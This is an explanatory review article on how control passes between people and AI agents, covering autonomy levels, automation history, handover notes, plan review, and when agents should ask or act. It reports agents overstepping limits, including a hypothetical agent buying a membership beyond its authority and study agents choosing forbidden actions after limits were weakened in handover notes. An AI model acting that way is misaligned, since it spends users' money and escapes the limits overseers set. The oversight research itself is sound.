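# Handover of control between people and AI agents, and the visibility of what agents do

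## Agents, actions and who holds control

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as opening web pages, running commands or sending messages. People use agents to write software, gather information, shop and handle correspondence. While an agent works, control over the task passes back and forth between the person and the agent. The person delegates, the agent asks a question or reports, and the person may correct it, interrupt it or finish the job alone. Each transfer of control is a handover. How a handover goes depends a good deal on visibility, meaning how much the person can find out about what the agent is doing or has done. Some agents return only a result, while others show every step.

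Researchers have never agreed on what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and find it again in the definitions that leading companies use. OpenAI defines agents by whether the system accomplishes tasks independently for the user, and Anthropic by whether the model directs its own process and tool use. The confusion extends to users. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over, and hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it. Shome's team called this "prompt gambling".

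### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program that gives it tools, which are functions for reading or changing things outside the model. A person gives an instruction, and the agent then works in a loop. The model drafts a plan and picks an action, and the program carries out the action and adds the result (a web page, an error message, somebody's reply) to the material the model uses to pick the next action. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer, the agent reaches a time or cost limit, or somebody stops it.

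Suppose a user asks an agent with access to her email, calendar and payment card to arrange a family visit to a museum. The agent checks the calendar and finds two free Saturdays. It then searches the email and finds a message in which the user's sister mentions being away on one of them, so it opens the museum's booking page for the other, where the 11 o'clock slot has four places left. If the page had announced a closed gallery, the agent's next action would have been different. Neither the user nor the developer wrote this sequence down in advance, so it takes some work to say who controls it.

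Actions also differ in their lasting effects. Opening the calendar changes nothing, whereas paying for non-refundable tickets spends money the user can't get back. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself, which depends on what the tool does and what a rollback would require in practice. Reversibility doesn't depend on who authorises the action, so the tickets remain non-refundable even if the user approves the purchase.

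### Three powers of control

What happens in a task is easier to follow if control of the agent is split into three powers: choosing the next action, permitting it and stopping it. A party has the power to choose when its output determines which action comes next. It has the power to permit when the action cannot go ahead without its consent, and the power to stop when it can halt the action, or the whole run, before the effect is complete.

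Suppose the agent has filled in the booking form for four tickets at 11 o'clock. The agent chose this purchase, since the user never mentioned a time. She did tell it to ask before spending money, so the payment waits for her answer on her phone, and she has the power to permit it. The bank shares this power because it can decline the card. But she is on a train and the agent runs on a laptop at home, so her husband has the power to stop it by closing the program, and she does not. The agent, the user and her husband all control the same booking at once, each in a different sense. A second after she taps "yes", the museum has the money and her husband can no longer stop the purchase.

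Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that people usually make the outcome they want far more explicit than the authority they are handing over to get it. They discuss a personal assistant, much like this one, with access to calendar and email. It might reasonably move a routine appointment without asking, but cancelling an important meeting would go too far, and a user who only asks it to organise a busy week has not specified that limit.

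Saying that an agent holds a power means only that the next action comes from the agent. *Mind The Gap* (2026) criticises Singapore's governance framework for describing an AI system with no human in the loop as having "full control", on the ground that no AI system has control in a deliberative sense. This is a fair criticism of the phrase, but it doesn't affect the three powers, because we can establish whether a payment needs the user's consent without settling what goes on inside the model.

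### Capability, autonomy and authority

An agent's capability, autonomy and authority are easy to confuse. Capability is what the agent can do successfully. Autonomy is how far its developers designed it to work without a person's involvement. Authority is what somebody has permitted it to do.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that an agent's autonomy is separate from its capability. They describe autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make without changing the model, the tools or the environment. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. They also treat the range of available tools as separate. An agent with only a calculator may process sums all day without supervision, while an agent with dozens of tools may keep pausing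 for feedback.

An agent's authority comes from the user, or from whoever else has the right to grant it, and can be much narrower than what the agent is technically able to do. The museum agent can spend up to the card's limit, but the user has permitted it to buy only four single-day tickets. If it buys an annual family membership because that is cheaper over three visits, it has overreached, meaning that it has acted outside what she asked for or permitted. This is overreach even if the arithmetic is right and the purchase goes through.

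Agents can also have more autonomy than their capabilities support. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) sent email, executed commands and managed files on their own, but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner. The paper places them on a six-level scale from Reuth Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025). At level 2, an agent carries out well-defined sub-tasks alone. At level 3, it also monitors its own limits and transfers control to a person when it reaches them. An agent that only gets stuck and waits does not meet level 3. A benchmark that scores only task completion gives little information about whether an agent can recognise its limits and hand over control.

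### Levels of automation and the five user roles

The practice of ranking machines by how much they do alone goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles. Later writers usually reproduce its ten levels in a condensed form. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer lists options at level 2, narrows them at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto. From level 7 upward the computer acts first. It always reports to the person afterwards at level 7, reports on request at level 8, and reports at level 9 only if its own rules call for it. Level 10 leaves the person out altogether. The scale therefore covered visibility from the start, but it combined visibility and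 permission in a single number, so it cannot describe a machine that acts without approval and still shows each step as it goes.

Feng and colleagues rank agents on five levels by the role left to the user. For each level, they describe how the same agent would handle a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The museum visit could also be described at each level.

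When the user is the *operator*, she does the planning. She opens her calendar and the museum's website, and the agent offers help, such as a summary of the page on wheelchair access. It takes only actions that she has invoked or approved.

When the user is a *collaborator*, the agent drafts a plan and she edits it directly. She keeps the phone call to her mother and leaves the tickets to the agent. They work at the same time and can both see a shared record of progress, and she can take over the half-completed booking form whenever she likes. Feng and colleagues say this level requires that control can pass in both directions.

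When the user is a *consultant*, the agent plans and carries out most of the work and asks her for knowledge and preferences, such as whether the children would rather see dinosaurs or trains. She can pause it, comment and request changes, but she may have no way to take over filling in the form herself. Yes-or-no buttons are not enough because the agent needs more detailed answers.

When the user is an *approver*, the agent shows her its plan for information only. It chooses the Saturday and the 11 o'clock slot itself, and contacts her when it is stuck, needs a password, or reaches a consequential action such as the payment. It would ask a consultant what sort of visit she wants, but it gives an approver a finished proposal to accept or reject.

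When the user is an *observer*, the agent books, pays and invites the family, and finds another museum if the first has sold out. She can only read a log of its activity and use an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They suggest that these agents may be justified where they work in a sealed environment, or where human intervention would make the result worse.

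The three powers change unevenly across the roles. The power to choose passes to the agent early, between operator and consultant. The power to permit shrinks to selected actions for the approver, and the observer does not have it at all. The observer can still stop the agent, but only with an off-switch that ends the good work along with the bad.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used these roles to select products, documenting 30 widely used agents that all reached at least the collaborator level. Measuring an agent's level is harder. Feng and colleagues propose that an evaluator first run the agent on a task without help, then with approvals only, then with consultation, and so on until it passes a chosen accuracy threshold. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. This fits poorly with their own definition, because a weak agent designed to run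 unattended would fail the unaided round and might be assigned a low level. The procedure seems to measure how much help an agent needs, which is closer to capability.

### One level for a whole system

During the museum task, the user is an observer while the agent looks up opening hours, a collaborator while they word a message to an easily offended uncle, and an approver for the payment. Assigning the agent the highest of these levels of autonomy would overstate its independence, and assigning the lowest would hide the stretches when nobody is watching. Mirsky and colleagues note that decision authority can vary between gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The level also depends on how broadly the task is defined. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) gives the example of a system that fully automates writing a simple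 sorting program but only assists with the algorithms lecture that the program is for. Similarly, an agent may automate buying tickets but only assist with the family outing.

The natural reply is to assign a level to a moment or step rather than to a whole product. "At payment, the user is an approver" is precise, and anyone can check it by trying to pay. But the product then no longer has a single label, and the developer has to state the arrangement for each kind of action. Feng and colleagues offer something in between with their "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would certify the maximum level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate. Knowing the maximum level is useful to a regulator, but it doesn't show how control shifts within that limit, which is mostly what a user has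 to deal with.

*Mind The Gap* makes a more radical criticism of the EU AI Act, the US standards body NIST and Singapore's framework, which all treat autonomy as a matter of degree, whereas the paper sees a break in architecture. The criticism has some merit, because a user who moves from approver to observer loses all of her power to permit actions. But it applies more to a continuous scale than to the five roles, which are categories that require different controls and whose order is incidental.

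### The older debate

Engineers and psychologists were arguing about divided control long before language models, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set the terms for much of that debate. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined process plants and flight decks, where designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with an arbitrary remainder, which is to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Both tasks are hard for people. Vigilance studies had shown that even a motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Manual skill decays without practice, so an operator who takes over in an emergency may have become a novice just when the process needs unusual handling. Decisions also depend on a mental picture of the current state, which takes time to build. Operators of manual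 plants used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking charge.

Bainbridge argues that if a plant uses a computer because it decides faster and on more factors than a person can, no person can verify in real time that it is deciding correctly. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Plants made operators keep a written log to force them to pay attention, but this does not help much. Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

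Not all of this applies to a museum booking, because the user can usually take ten minutes to catch up, which may not be possible with a chemical reactor. But the user still lacks a picture of what has happened. If she returns at the payment page, after forty actions she did not see, she has to reconstruct why the agent picked this date and whether it ever checked with the sister.

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, accepted the symptoms but disputed the cause, blaming poor feedback in *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989), which the Royal Society published the following year. He starts from the engineering idea of a control loop, which compares a system's actual state with the desired state and corrects the difference. A pilot flying by hand is part of that loop, but one supervising an autopilot is outside it and doesn't know what is happening unless something reports back. In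 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated without alerting the crew until it could correct no further, and the aircraft rolled into a dive of 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. In another incident, an autopilot compensated for a massive fuel leak, again without alerting the crew, who found the leak only because the second officer remarked on an odd gauge reading.

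Norman then asks the reader to imagine a captain who hands the controls to the first officer instead. To the captain, this is also automation. But a first officer who had to correct more and more would probably say so, and the captain would start looking for the reason. Norman's remaining case involves no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated, perhaps by a heart attack, during the approach. The first officer made nearly all the required callouts and heard nothing back, but he was not alarmed because this captain hardly ever answered. The crew had fallen out of the loop in much the same way as they can with automation.

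This evidence is only suggestive, since it consists of a few incidents and a thought experiment that Norman was still planning to turn into a real experiment. The incidents do show that people can miss information in plain view, which matters for agents too. Both autopilots turned the control wheel as they compensated, in full view of the crew. When Norman took part in an informal replay of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the second officer missed the wheel again, although he had read the accident report. Someone reading a trace, the record of an agent's steps, can miss information in the same way. Feedback also doesn't solve every problem Bainbridge raises, because a well-informed operator can still be out of practice.

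Norman also held that automation causes the most trouble at an intermediate level of intelligence, when it can take over routine work but cannot handle abnormal situations or report sensibly on itself. He repeated the point in a later essay on self-driving cars, arguing that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because supervisors grow complacent. Human-factors researchers, meanwhile, hoped that intermediate levels of automation would keep operators involved and aware. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which reports an experiment with a dynamic control task, belongs to this line of work. The two views conflict less than they seem to. Norman's "intermediate" refers to capability and the researchers' to the division of work, so a designer can give a highly capable system a moderate share of the work.

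By the 1990s people were having the same argument about ordinary software. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated whether people should operate their computers or delegate to them. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland defended direct manipulation, in which the user acts on visible objects through quick, reversible steps and sees the effect at once. His FilmFinder plotted thousands of films by year and popularity and let the user narrow them down with sliders, updating within a tenth of a second. He argued that people who can see and predict what a system does will take responsibility for the result, and that talk of intelligent agents undermines this. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab replied that the web had become too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, that most users had no training, and that overloaded people delegate. She said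 she would not repair her own car however good the interface. One of her group's agents sold second-hand goods on a campus marketplace within limits set by its user, such as "ask $12 for this CD, go no lower than $9, you have two months".

Maes argued that people who delegate to an agent give up control of the details, as they do with a mechanic, but not all control. She wanted users to be able to understand what an agent does, take control when they want it and bypass the agent altogether. Shneiderman said he might have written her closing slide himself. They nearly agreed on a design that puts a predictable interface over adaptive software. They agreed less about responsibility. Shneiderman thought the language of agents obscured it, while Maes thought it was no harder a problem for agents than for other software.

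Maes's optimism was conditional, though. When asked about cockpits and medical systems, she said she had deliberately chosen applications where mistakes do little harm, because it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. She said a wrong web page was no big deal. An agent with a payment card and access to the family's email can do much more harm by mistake.

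## Handing over a task and handing it back

Some of these mistakes start with the instruction. "Arrange a family visit to the museum" gives the agent little more than a goal. The agent also needs to know the limits on what it may do (four single-day tickets, no payment without asking), the current state of the task (the user has already phoned her mother) and the decisions that are still open, such as whether the uncle is coming. The agent has to report the same four things when it hands the task back. If it stops at the payment page with the message "Ready to pay for 11 o'clock", the user learns the state of the task but not that her sister never confirmed the date.

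If a user forgets to give the agent a date it needs, she tends to find out quickly because the agent gets stuck. But if she forgets to set a spending limit, the agent carries on, and she finds out when she sees her bank statement.

### Limits that weaken on the way

A handover note can also mention a limit without presenting it as binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using chains of agents that handled invented company requests. In each run, the first agent reviewed a request and correctly identified a condition that had to be met first, such as security approval before anyone sent a summary to an outside company. A second agent wrote a handover note, and a third chose an action from that note without access to the full policy. In one example, the note mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality to complete later. The third agent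 acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

Across the 1,296 runs, the third agent never chose a forbidden action when the note repeated the original finding in full. Notes that left the approval for someone further down the line to sort out reduced the requirement to a caveat, or lost part of it, in 76.7% of cases, and the third agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8% of those runs. Summarising through several stages weakened 97.2% of the notes but led to forbidden actions in only 31.9% of runs, so checking only the final action would have missed most of the weakened notes.

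Sun and colleagues break a limit into four parts: an instruction to stop, the condition that lifts it, the person who can meet that condition, and what the agent may do in the meantime. For the museum visit, this might be "Don't buy tickets until my sister confirms the date. If you can't reach her, ask me." The researchers added all four parts to 64 damaged notes and ran each note through two set-ups of the third agent. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% of runs to none. The instruction to stop mattered most. In a related comparison, adding only that instruction ("don't buy yet") cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the unmet condition ("my sister hasn't confirmed") left them at 73.4%.

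Telling the third agent to check for authorisation worked nearly as well, with forbidden actions in 1.6% of runs. But this did not change the notes, so any later agent would receive the same weak wording.

These percentages don't show how often limits weaken in ordinary use. The researchers designed the notes to test particular distortions, and they told the third agent to trust the note and not to let a mere caveat stop it. Still, that instruction is close to what delegation usually involves, because whoever takes over a task has to rely on what the last party wrote down.

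Passing on the entire record is a risky remedy because a long record also carries mistakes. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a cheaper and a stronger model partway through coding tasks. They always kept the edited files and varied how much of the first model's record the second model received. When the stronger model took over with the full record, it made up less than half of the difference in success rate between the two models (47% for a pair of Anthropic's Claude models and 36% for a pair of OpenAI's GPT models). With only the files, it made up 64% and 84%, respectively.

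The record helped in the other direction, when a cheaper model took over from a stronger one. The cheaper Claude model kept 50% of the stronger model's advantage with the full record and 28% without it, and the GPT pair showed the same pattern. So the value of a record depends on how good the work in it was. For the Claude pair, discarding the cheaper model's work and starting again with the stronger model solved more tasks than continuing with the full record, and it cost less, an average of $0.90 a task against $1.61.

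Ganz and colleagues studied models, not people, so the lesson for users is tentative. Someone who takes over a muddled booking may be better off with the goal, the limits and the half-filled form than with forty steps of the agent's reasoning, as long as she also learns from the note that her sister hasn't answered.

### Planning together

A user can supply many of the missing limits and decisions by reviewing a plan before the agent starts, while it is still easy to change. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft Research prototype built around such a review. The agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the list directly, ask for changes in a message or request a new plan, and the agent does nothing further until she accepts it. Program code would allow more complicated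 plans, but most users would struggle to read it.

Once work is under way, control can pass in both directions. The user can pause the agent, operate its browser herself and then let it resume. The agent can ask her for help, for example with a CAPTCHA, but it is instructed to do its best without her first. If the plan stops working, the agent drafts another and needs her approval again. Mozannar and colleagues settled on the instruction about when to ask through informal testing, and note that they had no data labeled with the right moments to interrupt someone.

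They did measure what help could achieve, using a second language model in place of the user. On 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that calls for web research and tool use, the system answered 30.3% correctly on its own. With a simulated user who had notes on how a person had solved each question, it reached 51.9%, although it asked for help in only 10% of tasks. This gain overstates the value of an occasional question, because the simulated user also commented on the plans and provided the final answer in 18% of tasks, and because people rarely have a worked solution to a task they are delegating.

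Twelve people with some experience of agents then used the real system for an hour, running three tasks at once. One task, similar to the museum visit, was to find out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Seven participants edited plans before the work began, usually to add their own preferences. Reviewing the plans didn't prevent every problem. When looking up prices, the agent assumed that one participant was not a Washington resident. Another participant noticed that it was taking prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust it anyway. Three complained that the agent hadn't taken their changes to the plan into account.

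Participants also differed in how easily they could return to a task. Some picked it up from the agent's summaries. One found it hard to work out what the agent had done after missing it as it happened, and two asked for a short statement of each task's status. These comments come from a small group using the system for the first time, but they fit Bainbridge's point that a person who steps in needs to understand the current state.

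The question of residence only came up once the agent was looking at prices. Many decisions come up only during the work, so a plan fixed in advance can't include them. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built *Cocoa*, a system that alternates planning and work to help scientists with literature research inside a document editor. The agent proposes a plan, and the user assigns each step to the agent or to herself. When the agent reaches one of her steps, it pauses and highlights the step. She can also correct the result of a finished step, for instance by removing irrelevant papers, and the agent continues from the corrected version. If she rewrites a step so that the later ones no longer make sense, Cocoa drafts replacements for them.

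Cocoa lets the user choose who does each step, a design based on interviews with nine doctoral students. They wanted help with finding and understanding papers but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves, partly because that was where they got their ideas. If a version of Cocoa were used to plan the museum visit, the user would assign herself the call to her mother and give the agent the ticket search. If the agent then found that the dinosaur gallery was closed, she could change the remaining steps without starting over.

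In a lab study with 16 researchers, Cocoa gave people more control over the agent's direction than a chat window did and was no harder to use. The chat window ran the same underlying agent but had no editable plan, so the study doesn't show whether the benefit came from alternating between planning and work or from having a plan at all. Seven researchers also used Cocoa in their own work for a week and valued the explicit division of labour.

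### Whether planning together produces warranted trust

A user who has reviewed and accepted a plan may well trust the agent more, but that trust is warranted only if she would have distrusted a bad plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model. The participants used the agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, exchanging currency and paying off a credit card. One group could edit the agent's plans, another could approve or change each action, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither. Three of the initial plans were sound and three had flaws.

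Editing plans did not make trust more accurate overall. In all four groups, about half of the judgements matched the quality of the plan, because people trusted nearly every plan. They judged sound plans correctly 75% to 97% of the time, depending on the task and group, but flawed ones only 3% to 27% of the time.

In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into a single step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it never made the second transaction. Nobody who had to accept the plan got the right result, but 10–13% of those who could edit it did, because splitting the step in two solved the problem. Participants also made good plans worse. The alarm plan started with the top score of 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 in the groups that could edit it. Those groups also got the correct result less often, at 75–82% compared with 89–95% in the groups that couldn't edit.

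He and colleagues used a strict measure of trust, counting it as misplaced whenever a plan scored below 5, even if the plan would have worked. The flawed credit card plan gave the right result 78% of the time when the agent ran it alone, so trusting it was not foolish. This objection doesn't apply to the currency plan, which never worked without editing, yet no more than 27% of any group distrusted it.

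Participants' involvement during the work clearly helped in one task, planning a trip to Japan, where the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't fit the request. With no involvement, 6% of participants ended up with a correct result, compared with 23% of those who could correct the agent's actions but not its plan. Most of the people who had the chance to fix the itinerary still didn't. Participants who took part in planning also reported more mental effort and frustration.

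### Acting, asking or doing nothing

No plan covers everything, so an agent needs a rule for when to hand a decision back. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) took one from decision theory, which compares options by expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The paper tried to combine the two sides of the 1997 debate between Shneiderman and Maes. Its example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut used a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of each option, it did nothing, asked her, or filled in a draft appointment without asking.

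Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. The expected utility of acting is

p × (value of acting when she wants it) + (1 − p) × (value of acting when she doesn't).

The expected utility of doing nothing is the same sum with the values of *not* acting in each case. If these are the only two options, the agent should act when the first sum is larger. The sums are equal at a threshold probability, p*, which follows from the stakes:

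p* = L / (L + G).

Compared with doing nothing, G is the gain from acting when the user wants the action, and L is the loss from acting when she doesn't. The larger L is, the surer the agent has to be that she wants the action before it acts.

Suppose the museum agent is 90% sure that the tickets it has found are the ones the user wants. A right purchase is worth 10, a wrong non-refundable purchase is worth −100, and doing nothing is worth 0. Buying is better than doing nothing only if the probability of being right is above 100/110, or about 0.91, so 90% is not quite enough. The expected value of buying is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Now suppose the agent can ask the user first, and the interruption is worth −2. If the user approves every right purchase and refuses every wrong one, the expected value of asking is 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. If a wrong purchase is worth only −10, perhaps because the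 museum refunds most of the price, the expected value of buying is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, which is better than asking.

| Option | Wrong purchase costs 100 | Wrong purchase costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy without asking | −1 | 8 |
| Ask a perfect checker | 7 | 7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The agent is equally confident in both columns. Whether it should ask depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so a single confidence threshold for all actions makes little sense.

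Real users miss some mistakes, so suppose the user still approves all the right purchases but catches only a share c of the wrong ones. In the non-refundable case, asking then yields 9 − 10 × (1 − c) − 2 = 10c − 3. This beats acting only if c is above 0.2, and beats doing nothing only if c is above 0.3. If she catches a quarter of the wrong purchases, asking is better than buying without asking, but doing nothing is better still. The currency task of He and colleagues suggests that such low values are possible, because few participants distrusted a plan that could not work. But distrusting a plan in a survey differs from refusing a payment, so c has to be measured from what people actually approve.

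The agent's estimate of p can also be wrong. If it estimates p at 0.99 when the true figure is 0.9, it will calculate a value of 8.9 for acting and 7.9 for asking. It will then buy the tickets without asking, although the true expected value of doing so is −1. LookOut's estimates at least came from a classifier with a narrow job. An agent that handles any request has to judge many kinds of wish, and Mirsky and colleagues note that the confidence an agent expresses is separate from its ability to tell its right judgements from its wrong ones.

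Horvitz also listed ways to make the choice less stark. One is to do less but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify a day and time in an email, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. The museum agent could fill in the booking form and stop before the payment, which saves the user most of the work without risking any money. Another is to make questions less burdensome. In the Magentic-UI study, two participants wanted the agent to ask several questions at once instead of spreading them out. Three found it excessive to have to approve the new plan after asking for a change to it.

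### When nobody answers

If the user was too busy to respond, LookOut waited and then withdrew its question. That is fine for a calendar entry, but museum tickets can sell out while the agent waits. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, dealt with this problem in a research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had an agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and volunteered its user for presentations. The hardest and most frequent decision was whether the user would make it to a meeting on time. Friday often had only rough information about the user's location. It could guess wrong, but if it asked and waited, the user's colleagues might be sitting in the meeting room, unsure whether to start.

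Earlier methods made the agent commit to either deciding alone or handing over the decision and waiting. Scerri and colleagues had tried this in their own system, and it failed badly. They replaced it with *transfer-of-control strategies*, which are sequences of moves the agent plans in advance. A means that the agent tries to decide, H that it hands the decision to a human, and D that it changes the arrangements to gain time, for example by telling everyone that a meeting will start late. Under the strategy ADH, the agent first tries to decide alone. If it can't do so in time, it postpones the meeting, and if it still has no decision, it asks the user. Other strategies can start with the human and return the decision to the agent if no reply arrives.

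The agent picks the strategy with the highest expected utility for the whole team, allowing for late replies, poor replies and the possibility that the user never saw the message. Scerri and colleagues calculated this with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing the best action in each situation by considering what may follow. Looking ahead matters because repeated small delays can be worse than one larger delay at the start.

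The worked example shows how gaining time can be worthwhile. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the user, on her train, replies before the tickets sell out, and that the agent buys nothing without a reply. Asking a perfect checker in the non-refundable case is then worth 0.5 × 9 − 2 = 2.5. If the museum will hold the tickets for a fee of 1, and the extra time raises the chance of a reply to 90%, the value rises to 0.9 × 9 − 2 − 1 = 5.1. Buying the tickets anyway when she doesn't reply would lower the value slightly, because a purchase without her answer is worth −1 on average. In the case where a mistaken purchase loses less, the agent wouldn't need to ask.

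Over several months the Fridays made many thousands of decisions about who should be in control, and they often transferred control more than once because somebody hadn't responded. Scerri and colleagues report that these decisions were consistently sensible, but they were assessing a system their own group used. In separate experiments, the agents made more decisions themselves as the penalty for handing over control rose. They also made more decisions themselves when the penalty for changing the arrangements was very low or very high than when it was in between.

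The users sometimes wanted to be sure that they would make a certain decision themselves, so the researchers let them forbid or require particular actions. For the museum visit, one such rule is "never pay without asking me", which holds even when the agent calculates that buying is better.

Mirsky and colleagues recommend reviving these methods for agents based on language models, which can fail in more ways. The calculation would have to include uncertain results from tools, actions already under way and whether an action can be undone. They also want agents to keep a list of outstanding commitments next to the record of the work, so that a failure leads to coordination with the people affected and not just to another attempt by the model. For instance, if the agent reserves tickets and then gives up, somebody has to release them. They warn that passing a decision to a person achieves little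 if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. In the worked example, someone who replies without knowing what she is approving raises the chance of an answer but not c.

### Where to place checkpoints

An agent that asked the user about every step of a thirty-step task would save very little work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried to work out when an agent should interrupt the user. They began by watching eight people supervise three commercially or publicly available agents on five tasks, including planning a trip, filling a shopping cart and playing the cooking game *Overcooked*. In most of the tasks, participants checked the result only at the end, which is how most current agents work. Seven of the eight disliked this, and six said that being able to take control at any time didn't help much because they still didn't know when to look.

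Participants dealt with errors in much the same way across tasks. They first *confirmed* whether the result looked right. If it didn't, they *diagnosed* the problem by checking the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. Then they *corrected* it by telling the agent what to do differently, and the agent *redid* the work from that point on. All 40 trials included the first stage, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 to a correction. In five trials participants failed to find an error, sometimes because it was unclear what counted as one, as with a hotel that cost a little more but had better transport links. Two experienced *Overcooked* players skipped straight to the suspicious moments instead of starting from the beginning. In two trials with documents, participants downloaded the file and fixed it themselves.

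The researchers turned this pattern into a formula for the time a task can be expected to take. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check at step j. In simplified notation, the expected time from i to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = C(j) + P(i, j) × R(j) + Σ F(m) × [D(i+1…m) + K(m) + E(m…j) + R(m − 1)].

C(j) is the time she needs to check at step j. P(i, j) is the probability that the agent has made no mistake since step i, and R(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end. The sum has one term for each step m at which the agent could have made its first mistake, and F(m) is the probability that the first mistake happened there. D is the time to inspect the steps up to the mistake, K is the time to explain the correction, and E is the time the agent takes to redo the work from step m to step j. R(m − 1) is the shortest expected time from the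 last correct step to the end. The algorithm starts at the end of the task and works backwards, choosing for each i the next checkpoint j with the smallest T.

Checking more often takes more of the user's time but leaves fewer steps to inspect and redo after a mistake. One of the researchers' tasks had eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance of success, so the agent would complete all eight without a mistake only about 34% of the time. A check after four steps would find no mistakes about 59% of the time, and fixing any it did find would mean repeating at most four steps.

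The model rests on four assumptions that Zhou and colleagues state openly:

- The result is clearly either right or wrong.
- The user doesn't know the task well, so she reviews the steps in order.
- A mistake affects what follows. In the formula, every state after the first mistake counts as wrong.
- Once she has verified a step, all the earlier steps count as correct.

A museum visit fits some of these assumptions better than others. If the agent picks the wrong Saturday, every later step is wrong too. But whether 11 o'clock is a good time is a matter of taste, and a user who sees a neat booking page for the right day could easily miss that the agent never contacted her sister. Under the fourth assumption, that omission would then count as settled.

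Zhou and colleagues tested the checkpoints on 48 people in a simulated environment. Each person supervised an agent in a shopping task, an image-editing task and *Overcooked*, once with checkpoints placed by the model and once with a single check at the end. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps. The researchers fixed the agent's speed and placed a mistake early, in the middle or late in the task, except in one trial per participant that had no mistake. With checkpoints, average task time fell by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. The reduction was largest for shopping (17.44%) and smallest for image editing (7.46%). Participants spent more time confirming, but they saved more time on diagnosing mistakes and waiting for the agent to redo its work. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) said they preferred the intermediate checkpoints, and seven preferred to check at the end.

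Nearly all of the saving came from trials with early mistakes, where checkpoints cut the total time by about 29%. For mistakes in the middle the difference was about 2%, and for late mistakes the checkpoints made the task 4.5% slower, presumably because a late mistake leaves little to redo and the user has already spent time on the earlier checks. The result also depends on how often agents make mistakes, and six of each participant's seven trials contained one. A more reliable agent would need fewer checkpoints and save less time with them. The study compared the model's checkpoints only with a check at the end, so it provides better evidence for checking partway through than for the exact positions the formula gives. Evenly spaced checkpoints might have done about as well with these participants.

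People don't always want to check an agent's work where it tends to fail. Participants wanted more checks for important or difficult tasks and fewer for trivial ones, such as putting groceries in a cart. But agents often failed at the shopping task, so the model scheduled more checks than people expected for something so simple. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the extra checks may feel disruptive even when they save time.

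A more serious limitation is that the formula counts only time. A wrong date wastes a few minutes if the agent has only filled in a form, but loses the user the price of four tickets if the agent has paid. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money, risk and emotional burden to the model, and requiring some checkpoints for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is. For the museum visit, the agent would then confirm the date early, because many later steps depend on it, and ask again before paying, even though such a late check may well slow the task.

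## Stopping an agent and taking over its work

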